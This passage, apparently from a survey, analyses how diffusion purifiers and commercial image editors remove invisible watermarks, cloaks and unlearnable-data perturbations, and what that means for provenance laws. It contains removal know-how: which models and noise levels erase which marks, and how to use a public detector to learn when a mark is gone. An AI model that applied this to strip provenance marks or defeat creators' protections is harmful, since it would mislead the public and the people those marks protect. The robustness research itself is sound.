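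The new cloak may have done so poorly because its formula limits how far the picture can be from the original *after* editing, and SDXL changes a picture a good deal by itself. In the main experiment, portraits put through SDXL were further from the originals (31.1 decibels) than the cloaked portraits were before editing (33.9 decibels). The editor's own changes could therefore use up the allowed difference and leave little room for a cloak. Consistent with this, the calculation stopped improving after four steps.

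The researchers also describe cleaning the picture after each step and continuing from the cleaned version. This differs from computing gradients through the editor, the method that finally defeated DiffPure. Until someone tries that method against an image editor, this cloak's failure is only weak evidence that no cloak can survive.

SIREN trains a network to produce a coating that balances three aims: a fine-tuned model should learn it, people shouldn't see it, and a decoder should be able to detect it. When FLUX was added to this training, the training error never settled at a low value. The test traced none of the samples, compared with 99.1% for a coating trained the same way without FLUX.

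No SIREN mark survived, but there may never have been a usable mark to remove. The researchers also looked for the new coating with a decoder they had trained on the ordinary coating, and that decoder might miss a coating that works differently.

### Commercial editors and older watermarks

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues tested six commercial editors: OpenAI's GPT Image 1, 1.5 and 2, and Google's Nano Banana, Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2. They applied three older watermarks to sets of 100 photographs, including detailed scenes, scenes with large flat areas and scenes with text. They kept only pictures whose message the decoder read correctly before editing. Each picture went through each editor once, with no feedback from the decoder, producing 1,800 outputs.

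The table gives the bit error rate for each watermark, the mean of the three, and the average PSNR between the marked and edited pictures.

| Editor | DwtDct | DwtDctSvd | RivaGAN | Mean error | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 14.0 dB |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 15.1 dB |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 17.0 dB |
| Nano Banana | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 20.5 dB |
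| Nano Banana Pro | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 25.9 dB |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 30.3 dB |

These error rates can determine whether a detector finds the mark. Suppose a message has 32 bits and the detector requires 23 matches, as in the previous section. A RivaGAN mark would match about 28 bits on average after Nano Banana 2, so the detector would usually find it. After GPT Image 2 it would match about 20, and the detector would usually miss it.

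Ordinary image processing can do similar damage to some of these watermarks. Changing the contrast gave error rates of 0.13 for RivaGAN and 0.38 for DwtDctSvd, at least as high as those from Nano Banana 2, though the change was easy to see. None of the six conventional treatments damaged RivaGAN as much as GPT Image 2 did. The most damaging, a rotation, gave an error rate of 0.30.

The study gives no confidence intervals. It also doesn't cover SynthID or any watermark embedded in the starting noise, so it provides little evidence about the marks that AI companies now rely on.

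### Removing a mark by accident

The standard request in this study listed what the editor should preserve and also mentioned hidden information. Yang and colleagues left out one part at a time to see which mattered. With Nano Banana 2, the error rate for the DwtDct watermark was 0.411 under the standard request and stayed within 0.003 of that whichever part was missing. A minimal request gave 0.417. With GPT Image 2, the rate was 0.427 under the standard request and 0.422 under a minimal one. Yang and colleagues conclude that an editor can't protect watermarks just by refusing requests that contain suspicious phrases, because an ordinary request for restoration can have the same effect.

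That conclusion is reasonable, but the test is weak because it used only DwtDct. All six editors damaged this fragile mark to a similar degree, and a conventional denoiser damages it just as much, so the wording had little chance to make a difference. RivaGAN would have been more informative, since the damage to it varied widely between editors.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are Watermarked Images Editable?*, give better evidence of accidental removal. They used the editor FLUX.1 Kontext to make everyday changes to marked pictures, such as turning a church into a gothic cathedral or adding a butterfly to a scene. Each picture carried VINE, TrustMark or SleeperMark, all recent watermarks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detectors found only 16% to 24% of the marks in edited pictures of bedrooms, 34% to 42% in those of churches and 61% to 75% in those of general scenes.

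The editing instructions for bedroom and church pictures changed the whole scene, while some of those for general scenes changed only a small part. This probably explains much of the difference, although the bedroom and church pictures were also smaller.

The VINE results suggest that ordinary editing can damage marks more than deliberate cleaning does. When Pleimling and colleagues used FLUX to clean images, 87.8% of VINE marks remained detectable. When Wu and colleagues made ordinary edits with FLUX.1 Kontext, a related model, only 24% to 65% did, even though they used a more lenient threshold. An editor redraws nearly everything when asked for a different building, but keeps most of the picture when asked to clean it.

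How many marks survive also depends on the editor. DiffusionCLIP, an older editor that works directly on pixels, left 95% to 100% of the same three kinds of marks detectable.

Wu and colleagues tried to recover the lost marks by retraining the decoders on up to 3,200 edited pictures, but in the bedroom test the decoders still found at most 23%. They take this as a sign that the edits had erased the information. Another explanation is that the training pictures varied too little, since all 3,200 came from the same 50 photographs and the decoders memorised them.

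Retraining the editor worked much better. Their method, SafeMark, minimises

λ₁ · ‖y − y₀‖₁ + λ₂ · max(0, τ − A)

where y is the retrained editor's output, y₀ is what the original editor would have produced, and A is roughly the share of bits that the decoder reads correctly. The target for A is τ, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. The detectors then found 97.8% to 100% of the marks, and most edits looked almost the same as before.

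Wu and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the editor achieved this by stamping the same mark on every picture. The detectors flagged at most 1.1% of unmarked pictures after editing, and the editor also preserved messages that were not in its training data. An ordinary edit can therefore leave a watermark intact if the developer trains the editor to keep it.

Commercial editors may also add their own label. Yang and colleagues found markers of Content Credentials, a standard for signed records of a file's origin, in all 100 outputs they sampled from each company, though they couldn't verify the signatures. So a photograph could lose its owner's watermark and gain a record that points to the editor.

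### Do better editors erase more or less?

Pleimling and colleagues conclude that larger and more advanced models are better at removing protections. On their project page, *Are Existing Image Protections Already Obsolete?*, they say newer models are far better at it than older ones such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Yang and colleagues found the opposite trend. The mean error rate fell from 0.48 to 0.41 across OpenAI's three versions and also fell across Google's, while the edited pictures became more faithful to the originals.

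The two studies disagree partly about which models count as new. GPT Image 1, the GPT-4o generator, is the most advanced model in the study by Pleimling and colleagues but the oldest OpenAI editor in the other. Both studies found that it removes much of the watermark signal. It erased 99 of the 100 clearest PRC marks that FLUX had left, and it made the three older watermarks almost unreadable. It also had the lowest PSNR of the six commercial editors.

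Model size alone doesn't explain the results for the four open models either. The table shows how much of three protections remained after editing and, in the last column, how closely the edited PRC images matched the watermarked images.

| Model | Parameters | PRC detected | VINE detected | SIREN traced | PSNR (PRC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.9 billion | 87.8% | 98.6% | 14.7% | 23.3 dB |
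| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2 billion | 26.2% | 81.7% | 0.1% | 25.6 dB |
| SDXL | 6.6 billion | 0.0% | 72.0% | 0.0% | 24.0 dB |
| FLUX | 12 billion | 25.8% | 87.8% | 1.6% | 28.0 dB |

The claim that better models remove more depends mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which removed the least. FLUX, the largest of the other three models, removed less than SDXL in every column and less than Stable Diffusion 3 in two of the three columns. FLUX also copied the pictures most faithfully. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial editors.

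Stable Diffusion 1.5 changed the PRC pictures the most but still left most of the marks, so faithful copying can't fully explain why marks survive. SIREN's coating is designed to be processed by a diffusion model as meaningful content, and the model that the researchers later fine-tuned was also Stable Diffusion 1.5. A purifier of the same kind might therefore preserve the coating as part of the picture's content.

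Comparing noise levels helps reconcile the two trends. At its highest noise level, FLUX left 0.2% of PRC marks, and its pictures scored 25.9 decibels for fidelity. Stable Diffusion 3 changed the pictures by about the same amount (25.6 decibels) but left 26.2% of the marks. FLUX, the better model, therefore removed more marks for about the same loss of fidelity. At a lower noise level, it copied the pictures more closely and kept more of the marks.

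Users of the commercial editors in the other study had no such setting to adjust. Their developers appear to have used the improvement to make edits more faithful, so more of the watermark survived. A more capable editor could therefore remove more of a watermark when someone is trying to remove it, but less in everyday use. This interpretation rests on a few comparisons, and nobody has tested successive versions of one editor at equal fidelity.

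The trend also depends on the watermark. The error rate for DwtDctSvd fell from 0.42 to 0.27 across Google's three editors, but the rate for DwtDct stayed at about 0.41.

The choice of detection threshold can make an even larger difference. In *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) used five research image editors to make ordinary edits, such as swapping an object or changing the style. At least 99.4% of PRC marks remained detectable, compared with 25.8% after cleaning with FLUX. But Lee and Cho allowed a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100, a thousand times the rate Pleimling and colleagues allowed for PRC.

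The effect of the threshold depends on how far apart the detector's scores for marked and unmarked pictures are, which Lee and Cho measure as

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀) / √((σ₁² + σ₀²) / 2)

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and the spread of the scores for marked pictures, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those for unmarked ones. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, detecting 26% of marks at one false alarm in 100,000 corresponds to a d′ of about 3.6. The same scores would give a detection rate of about 90% at one false alarm in 100. The threshold could therefore account for most of the gap between the two PRC results, and the difference between editing and cleaning might account for the rest.

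Between 63% and 80% of Tree-Ring watermarks were still detectable after these edits, a lower rate than for PRC. The table of case studies lists 68.1% for Tree-Ring and 25.8% for PRC, but these figures aren't directly comparable because PRC had to meet a threshold a thousand times stricter.

An edit can also weaken a watermark while its detection rate stays high. After one edit, the six watermarks for which Lee and Cho could calculate a useful d′ had kept only 56% to 70% of it, although nearly all the marks other than Tree-Ring's were still detectable. After five successive edits, Tree-Ring's detection rate had dropped from 98% to 6%. Five other watermarks were still detected 100% of the time, but d′ had fallen for four of them.

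## What decides whether a hidden signal survives

FLUX removed nearly all trace of SIREN's coating but left most VINE marks readable. DiffPure's method made unlearnable data usable again, but it could not protect a classifier from a well-prepared attacker. The table compares the six cases, using results from Nie, Kassis, Dolatabadi, Hönig, Fan, Zhao, Pleimling and their colleagues. The last column mixes measures, so readers can't use it to rank the cases.

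| Signal | Who adds it | Who purifies | Who moves last | What the purifier must preserve | How much survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation against a classifier | An attacker | The classifier's operator | The attacker | The category of the object shown | Almost nothing if the attacker ignored the purifier, most of the effect if the attacker computed through it |
| Unlearnable data | The data's owner | The collector | The collector | What distinguishes the classes | Little on CIFAR-10: accuracy rose from 21% to 91% against error-minimising noise (95% with clean data) |
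| Cloak against style copying | The artist | The forger | The forger | The style | Little after noise and upscaling: judges preferred the copies 39% to 45% of the time (50% means no protection) |
| Cloak against voice cloning | The speaker | The cloner | The cloner | Fine details of the voice | Unclear: 60% to 65% of clones passed after AudioPure, but distortion caused many of the failures |
| Invisible watermark | The image generator's operator | Someone hiding a picture's origin | The remover, though the operator can still improve the detector | The look of the picture | Under 1% of three faint marks, over 99% of Tree-Ring marks |
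| Any of these, in a general editor | The owner or operator | The editor's user, perhaps unknowingly | The user | Whatever the request leaves alone | 1.6% for SIREN, 26% for PRC, 88% for VINE |

Removal seems easiest when the signal is small relative to the noise or compression, the model doesn't need it to reconstruct the scene, nobody designed it to resist that purifier, and the purifier acts after the signal is fixed. Each condition has a good example supporting it and at least one that doesn't fit.

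### Small beside the noise

StegaStamp's mark is much longer than DwtDctSvd's, and only heavy noise removed it. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) similarly offers a guarantee that diffusion purification works against marks that change a picture only a little, but stronger marks required a different attack. For sound, Fan and colleagues also found that stronger cloaks generally called for more diffusion steps than weaker ones.

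VINE is the exception because its mark survives compression better than its length would suggest. Based on the PSNR that Pleimling and colleagues measured, the mark has a length of about 12, not much more than DwtDctSvd's 9.5. Compression autoencoders removed nearly all the DwtDctSvd marks, but one of them left 97.6% of VINE marks detectable, even at a stricter threshold. VINE's marks probably survive because they use gradual changes, which compression tends to keep.

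It also matters how one measures "small". Gu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning*, compare the mark with the noise that an editor adds in latent space:

s = α‖Jδ‖² / ((1 − α) · d)

Here δ is the mark, J describes what the encoder does to a small change, α is the share of the picture in the noisy mixture, and d is the number of values in the latent representation. They argue that editors often add enough noise to push s towards zero, so nobody can tell the mark from the noise.

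But s is an average for a single value, and a detector that knows the pattern can combine all 16,384 values in Stable Diffusion's latent space. Even if s were only 0.001, the combined signal would be √(16,384 · 0.001) ≈ 4 standard deviations above the noise, and an ideal detector would find about 96% of such marks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. To hide a mark from that detector, the noise has to be large compared with the whole mark, not just with the change to any one value.

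### Nothing the model needs

Gu and colleagues point out that a well-designed invisible watermark resembles the noise that developers train denoisers to remove. FeatMark instead uses a visible feature, such as a beard, which a model must either include or leave out when it redraws the face. Purifiers that badly damaged the DwtDctSvd and RivaGAN marks hardly affected this feature.

Purifiers can remove a signal without recovering the original. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purifiers respond to small changes and finds that they rarely restore the clean picture and more often smooth the changes into one consistent direction. Liu and Wei's experiment gave a similar result.

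What a model needs also depends on the request, which would explain why ordinary edits removed more VINE marks than cleaning did.

SIREN fits this condition badly. Its designers computed the coating so that a diffusion model would learn it as part of the subject, but FLUX removed it anyway, possibly because FLUX treats as noise what another model treats as content. PRC also fits badly. Its mark helps determine the composition of the picture, while VINE adds its mark to a finished picture, yet DiffPure left only 28% of PRC marks detectable, compared with 99.1% of VINE marks. The PRC detector had to meet a threshold a hundred times stricter, which may explain some of the gap.

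### Not computed against that purifier

Classifiers provide the clearest support, as the table shows. Owners who include the purifier in their calculations have mostly not gained as much so far, either for portraits cloaked with SDXL in mind or for voices.

Part of this comes from a common shortcut that computes gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that the shortcut works for blurring and JPEG compression because they leave a clean picture nearly unchanged. Diffusion purifiers noticeably alter even clean pictures, so the shortcut's gradients point the wrong way. Fan and colleagues used it in one of their two attempts to make a voice cloak survive.

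The owner's task is also harder than the attacker's. Yang and colleagues, who designed AntiPure, describe two ways to compute a cloak δ against a purifier P:

make P(x + δ) as close as possible to x + δ, or as far from it as possible

A cloak of the first kind must pass through the purifier intact and then spoil the fine-tuning that follows, so the owner has to meet two goals with one faint change. Someone attacking a classifier only has to change one label. Yang and colleagues doubted that anyone could control a purifier so precisely. In their plots, purified pictures were spread much more widely than the gap between the clean and cloaked inputs, though plots of this type distort distances, so this is suggestive at best. They chose the second kind for AntiPure, which kept a modest effect after purification.

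### After the signal is fixed

Taken literally, this condition always holds, because even a classifier's purifier runs after the attacker has finished the picture. What differs is who *chooses* last. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, analyse this choice as a game in rounds. The owner wants to post photographs without teaching a company to recognise their face. Each round has three steps:

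1. The owner cloaks some new photographs with the best tool available and posts them.
2. The collector copies them and adds them to those saved in earlier rounds.
3. The collector trains a recognition model on any of the saved photographs, with any method known by then, and uses it on uncloaked pictures of the owner, such as stills from a security camera.

The owner can switch to a better cloak in the next round but can't change the photographs that the collector has saved. To stay unrecognised, the owner therefore needs the following:

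for every later round, every selection S of saved photographs and every training method T known by then, the model T(S) fails on clean photographs

The collector needs to defeat the cloaks only once. Suppose a training method discovered in round 5 defeats the cloaks from rounds 1 to 4. The collector can then train on those photographs and ignore everything the owner posts afterwards. A better cloak in round 6 makes no difference, because the owner's face has hardly changed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite research showing that a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30. They conclude that there will be no arms race, because the owner's improvements come too late to protect the photographs already posted.

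Hönig and colleagues apply the same reasoning to artists and to unlearnable data. It should also hold for voices, because an old recording usually works as well as a new one. It is weaker for cloaks meant to prevent editing, because someone who wants to alter a particular photograph needs that photograph. A better cloak therefore helps protect new pictures, at least until someone defeats it too.

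### Fawkes and LowKey

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested two public tools for cloaking faces, Fawkes and LowKey. Fawkes appeared in July 2020 and had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. LowKey appeared in January 2021. Both aim to make a recognition model associate a person with features that their uncloaked face doesn't have.

The tests used photographs of 530 celebrities. In each run, one person cloaked every photograph that the collector could train on, and the model then matched each uncloaked photograph of that person to the most similar saved face. The results are averages over 20 people.

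Against a model called WebFace, the cloaks worked well. The error rate was about 8% for people without protection and between 55% and 77% for people who used one of the tools. Other models gave very different results:

- The original Fawkes worked only against WebFace, which was also its surrogate model.
- Fawkes 1.0, an update from April 2021, caused a 100% error rate in its new surrogate, Celeb1M, and worked against several older models. It was ineffective against the newer MagFace and against CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI that the researchers had fine-tuned on faces.
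- LowKey worked against MagFace too, but the fine-tuned CLIP made errors on only 16% of the protected person's photographs. Its error rate on unprotected people was about 8%, so LowKey still had some effect.

None of these models purified the photographs; the cloak was still in the files but had no effect on them. Purification is therefore only one of the collector's options, and a cloak that survived every purifier could still fail.

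Switching to the newer cloak, Fawkes 1.0, didn't restore protection. When half of a person's photographs carried the original Fawkes cloak and half carried Fawkes 1.0, Celeb1M's error rate fell from 100% to 6%. A single uncloaked photograph online could also greatly weaken the protection.

A collector can study the cloaking tools, which must be public for ordinary people to use them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the tools on photographs of other people and trained WebFace to represent the cloaked and uncloaked versions of each photograph alike. Its error rate for protected people then dropped to the level for everyone else. This is easier than adversarial training because the cloak is fixed and can't be adapted to the new model. Pleimling and colleagues used a similar method to improve a purifier, fine-tuning SDXL on pairs of cloaked and uncloaked portraits, which raised the share of restored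 identities from 63.7% to 69.7%.

Cloaking tools could perhaps resist this by adding secret randomness for each user, so that a model trained on one person's cloaks learns little about another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that designing such a tool is an open problem and that the tool wouldn't stop a collector who waits.

The face tests mainly show that cloaks often fail against models unlike the surrogates used to make them. They are less direct evidence that waiting for newer models defeats a cloak, because MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0 and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey.

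A separate experiment with ordinary photographs tests the effect of time better. The researchers computed perturbations against four models that were current in 2015, then tried them on later ones. A model from December 2015 correctly labelled 8% of the perturbed pictures, compared with 57% for one from October 2020. Accuracy did not rise steadily, since one model from 2018 reached 49% but two from 2019 reached only 26% and 29%. A newer model won't always do better, but the collector can try them all and keep the best.

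### A weak defence and a strong attack

The order of moves explains how purification can fail to protect classifiers and still defeat cloaks. The two situations make different demands on the perturbation δ:

- A cloak needs one δ that works against every purifier P.
- An attack on a classifier needs, for each purifier P, some δ that works against it.

Unlike the owner, the attacker can choose δ to suit the purifier. Both results can therefore be true, because every purifier may have a weakness even if no single faint change exploits all of them. This fits the experiment by Wesego and Rooshenas, in which changes computed for one purifier mostly failed against another.

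Purification should therefore protect a classifier much better when its operator acts after the attacker. Someone who re-examines stored pictures with a purifier introduced after the attack is in the same position as the collector. An attacker who knows nothing about the purifier is also at a disadvantage, but may learn about it if they can submit many pictures and see the results.

Acting after a protective signal has been added helps the person removing it less if they can't check whether the removal worked. A face-recognition company can test its model on clean photographs, and a forger can look at the copies, but someone removing a watermark usually can't test the result with the detector.

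### When no detector could find the mark

Once a remover has purified a picture, the watermark's operator can't change the message in it and can only train a better detector on purified pictures. The information argument limits how much this can help.

It builds on the inequality introduced earlier: a model that draws its output y only from a representation Z can't restore what Z has lost. For a message m, the probability of getting a particular output is

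p(y | m) = Σ p(y | Z) · p(Z | m), summed over all possible Z

If Z has the same distribution for every message and when there is no mark, then the right-hand side is the same in every case, and so is the distribution of outputs. Any detector, including one not yet invented, will therefore flag marked and unmarked pictures equally often.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of old watermarks that hide a message in the lowest binary digit of each pixel value. If the purifier starts by rounding those digits away, the marked and unmarked pictures become identical, and the model cannot recover the message afterwards.

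Adding noise is less final. Zhao and colleagues describe the two extremes: with α = 0, nothing of the mark remains but nothing of the picture does either, and with α = 1, the marked picture comes back unchanged. In between, some information gets through. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, the amount is at most

(d / 2) · log₂(1 + s) bits

With the earlier values, s = 0.001 and d = 16,384, the limit is about 12 bits. No decoder could reliably read a 32-bit message from the result, but a detector might still detect the mark. An editor could therefore erase a user's account number from a picture while leaving evidence that a machine made it.

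Gu and colleagues prove that, for broad classes of pixel watermarks, the information about the message falls towards zero as edits become stronger. The results in their tables are hypothetical, so they don't show how quickly this happens in real editors. Some information may also remain when a decoder fails to read the message. To check, they suggest editing a marked and an unmarked copy of an image with the same request and the same random seed. If the two results were identical for every seed, no information about the mark would remain.

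A model that preserves a scene's layout also has to preserve some of the pattern of a semantic watermark such as Tree-Ring. To erase the mark, a purifier therefore has to change the picture visibly, though viewers may not mind the change. Repeated edits did make most Tree-Ring marks undetectable.

A very faithful editor keeps the mark even though Z could drop it. The editor copies faint details from the source that the scene doesn't require, as Nano Banana 2 did with much of RivaGAN's mark. Wu and colleagues deliberately trained an editor to do this.

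Present editors do not reproduce images faithfully enough to guarantee that a hidden mark survives. The DwtDctSvd marks that Zhao and colleagues measured changed photographs by an amount equivalent to 39.4 decibels, where a lower figure means a larger change. Nano Banana 2's outputs scored about 30 decibels, a change nearly three times as large, which could have removed a mark of that strength. An output is guaranteed to be closer to the marked picture than to the unmarked original only if it scores above about 45 decibels.

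## What this means for safety measures that rely on hidden signals

The six cases support a general argument against relying on hidden signals. It has three premises:

1. The safeguard is a change that people don't notice.
2. A capable model can produce a version without the change that suits people just as well.
3. Anyone who has the file can run such a model.

If all three hold, the safeguard is unreliable against anyone who wants to remove it. The argument doesn't apply to people who don't care whether the signal is there, and much of the disagreement about watermarks and cloaks is about how many people are in that group.

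### Objections to the premises

The first premise holds for most cloaks and for nearly every watermark added to an existing picture, because an artist can't accept a watermark that rearranges a finished painting. Some signals, such as those of Tree-Ring and FeatMark, are exceptions because they are part of what people see.

Half of the second premise is true almost by definition, because if people can't tell the marked picture from the unmarked original, the original suits them just as well. It is less certain that a model can produce the original, or something equally good, without having seen it. Zhang and colleagues argue that a persistent attacker always can, though their premises are hard to check. Results have varied between signals, and VINE lasted relatively well against FLUX, but an owner relying on a signal needs it to survive every model that appears while the file is online.

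Open models such as FLUX did most of the removing in the tests by Pleimling and colleagues. This weakens one objection to the third premise, that many of the best editors are commercial services whose operators can refuse requests and limit use. A better objection is that someone removing a watermark usually can't tell whether it has gone, but this obstacle is shrinking. In October 2025 only trusted testers could use Google's SynthID detector. Google has since opened it to everyone, and a new EU code of practice requires free detectors for any content the public might see. A public detector, which newspaper readers need to check pictures, also lets a remover learn when to stop. Limits on the number of checks hinder an automated search much more than they hinder a person with one picture.

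Even if all the premises hold, most people never try to remove anything. Suppose that 10% of those who pass off generated pictures as photographs try to remove the mark, that they succeed nine times out of ten, and that the detector finds 99% of the untouched marks. It then finds

0.99 · (1 − 0.1 · 0.9) ≈ 90%

of all the marked pictures. That would please a platform that wants to label most generated content. It would be little comfort to an election official worried about a single forged video, whose maker probably belongs to the 10%. The 90% is also optimistic, because ordinary edits remove some marks by accident.

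Defenders of cloaks also argue that a protection is worthwhile if it makes misuse more expensive. Whether the expense deters anyone depends on how many files they want. At the speed Dou and colleagues measured for DiffPure, about 2.5 seconds per small picture, cleaning a billion pictures would take almost 700,000 hours on one data-centre graphics card. The faster purifier of Dai and colleagues might cut that to about 16,000 hours, which a large company could afford. Cleaning twenty paintings takes less than a minute even with DiffPure. Higher costs may therefore discourage bulk collection for a while, but they barely protect an artist whom someone has singled out.

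### SynthID in practice

In their October 2025 account of SynthID, Gowal and colleagues worry about attackers who remove a watermark and attackers who forge one, for example to blame a company for a picture it didn't produce. They also distinguish attackers who can only send pictures to a service and see its responses from those who might have the encoder and decoder. An attacker who has the same picture with and without the watermark is especially dangerous, because subtracting one version from the other reveals the watermark.

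Google keeps the networks for its own products private and aims only to make attacks by outsiders too expensive to run at scale. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible.

Google published test results for SynthID-O, a variant for partner companies, on 10,000 photographs and 30 common edits, including colour changes, added noise, compression, rotation, cropping, overlaid text and combinations of edits. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector found 99.98% of marks when the strength of each edit varied at random and 99.72% when every edit was at its most severe. The best of seven other watermarks had detection rates of 90.6% and 83.4%. In the hardest test, which used severe combinations of edits, the detector still found 98.1% of marks, but the decoder misread about 14 of the 136 payload bits. After such an edit, Google could probably still tell that a picture came from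 an AI system, but it would need redundancy in the payload to work out which customer or model had produced it.

None of the 30 edits involves redrawing by a generative model. Gowal and colleagues list such redrawing among the attackers' tools, and they say they made SynthID robust to weak models of this kind, such as variational autoencoders. Their main results include no figures for these models, diffusion models or general-purpose editors. *MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mark survived an autoencoder on all 20 test images, but that stronger methods removed it from all 20.

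Google can update the decoder but not the marks in pictures already online, so Gowal and colleagues treat threats that require a change to the encoder as more urgent.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the output so that software can detect it. The marking must be robust "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account its cost and the state of the art. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

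Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which Google has signed. The code is based on the view that no single technique is good enough yet, so it generally requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark for images, audio and video.

The code requires signatories to ensure that their marks withstand typical processing, such as noise removal, upscaling and voice enhancement. Generative models now do all of these jobs, so this duty arguably already covers some purifiers. The duty for deliberate attacks, which include "regeneration", is weaker. Signatories must only assess how well their marks resist these attacks, and the code sets no minimum level of resistance. It also tells them to measure resistance by whether the system can verify that a mark is intact. That makes sense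 for forgery but is a poor measure of removal, because a completely removed mark leaves nothing to verify.

The code requires signatories to try to preserve the metadata on files that users upload, but it has no similar requirement for watermarks. An editing tool can therefore erase another company's watermark and add its own. Simple tools may not have to add one at all, because Article 50 exempts AI that only assists with standard editing. PhotoWorkout's *The EU’s Final AI-Label Rules Are Here* counts standard noise reduction and sharpening as exempt, and the law firm Covington read the draft guidelines the same way on noise reduction. An exempt denoiser could then remove a watermark without having to replace it. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large image model that redraws the whole picture to remove some grain. That would depend on whether the model substantially changes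 the picture or its meaning.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, uses stronger language. It requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio, and the disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". A 2025 amendment set the start date at 2 August 2026. The Act doesn't mention redrawing by a model, though its wording seems to cover any method of removal. But this requirement, too, applies only as far as is technically feasible, and a provider could argue that no invisible mark is extraordinarily difficult to remove with a good diffusion model.

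The Chinese labelling measures that took effect in September 2025 require visible labels on content that could mislead people and a hidden label in the file's metadata, but they only encourage watermarks. Cao and colleagues' survey of image watermarks slightly overstates this when it describes China as mandating them. The measures set no test for whether a mark survives redrawing, but they forbid people to remove labels maliciously or to supply tools for doing so. That ban could apply to someone who redraws a picture to get rid of its label, but not to someone who loses the label by accident.

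### Alternatives and how they fail

| Measure | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Software that adds the record, and websites that keep and show it | A screenshot or an upload can lose the record |
| Provider's logs and fingerprint matching | A provider that keeps a record of every output | False matches increase as the database grows, and pictures from open models never enter it |
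| Visible labels | A publisher who is willing to label | People who want to deceive leave the label off or crop it out |
| Editors that carry marks forward | Shared detectors, and a way to write the mark again | One editor outside the scheme is enough |
| Legal limits on use | An offender whom a court can identify and reach | The law usually acts after the harm |

The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, which is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity and underlies Content Credentials. A camera or generator computes a short digest of the file, adds details such as the date and the name of the software, and signs the result with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes even one pixel, the digest no longer matches the file. But removing the whole record is trivial, as Gowal and colleagues point out, and websites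 often do it by accident. C2PA therefore can't stop someone from hiding that a picture is AI-generated.

A signed record works much better than a hidden signal when the person holding the file wants the record to survive, as when a news agency wants to prove that a photograph came from its own camera. A forger can't produce a valid signature by redrawing the image, because signing requires the secret key. But the signature shows only where the file came from, so someone could still use a signing camera to photograph a fake image on a screen.

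The EU code combines metadata with a watermark so that one can survive when the other is lost. Suppose uploading destroys the metadata on 80% of pictures and ordinary processing destroys 5% of watermarks. If the losses were independent, 4% of pictures would lose both. The losses are unlikely to be independent when someone uses an image editor, because the editor redraws the picture, which can destroy the watermark, and writes a new file, which can drop the metadata.

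A fingerprint is a short numerical summary of what a picture looks like. The provider stores one for every output and compares suspicious pictures with the stored ones. A purifier has to preserve what people see, so it should also preserve much of the fingerprint, which gives this method an advantage over a faint watermark. The difficulty is false matches. If an unrelated picture matches any one stored fingerprint with probability q, and the database holds N of them, the chance of at least one false match is

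1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

provided the comparisons are independent. With q at one in a trillion, a database of 10 billion pictures would wrongly match about 1% of unrelated pictures, and one of 180 billion would wrongly match about 16%. Gowal and colleagues therefore suggest keeping fingerprints only for a limited time. They also propose using them together with watermarks against forgery: a picture would count as Google's only if it carried the right mark and matched a stored fingerprint. The EU code accepts logs and fingerprints as a supplement but not as the only measure.

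Visible labels need no detector, and they suit publishers who want to be open about using AI. Article 50 requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. The code offers three ready-made icons for this, and in user tests the versions with a word such as "modified" were easier to notice, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). However, a label in the corner of a picture is easy to crop out.

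Image-editing models could prevent much of the accidental loss of watermarks. Wu and colleagues trained one to keep almost all the watermarks in the pictures it edited. An editing model could also check each picture for a watermark before editing and add it again afterward, but this would require other companies' encoders, and sharing those would make forgery easier. A safer option might be for the model to record in its own watermark that the original was already marked. The EU code should help with the checking, since signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work with other companies' software. None of these measures helps with cloaks, because they contain no message to detect. An artist who doesn't want a picture edited would have to say so in the metadata and hope that the model's developer respects it.

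Legal limits apply even when a protective signal has been removed. Fraud with a cloned voice, for example, is a crime whether or not the recording was cloaked. But the victim still needs evidence, and a purifier can remove marks meant to provide it, such as SIREN's.

### What a fair test should include

The tests in earlier sections suggest that testers should test any new protection against a current general-purpose editor, noise followed by upscaling, ordinary handling such as cropping, and at least one purifier that the designers didn't use during development. For each file, they should count the result from the treatment that damaged the protection most. They should also run an adaptive attack.

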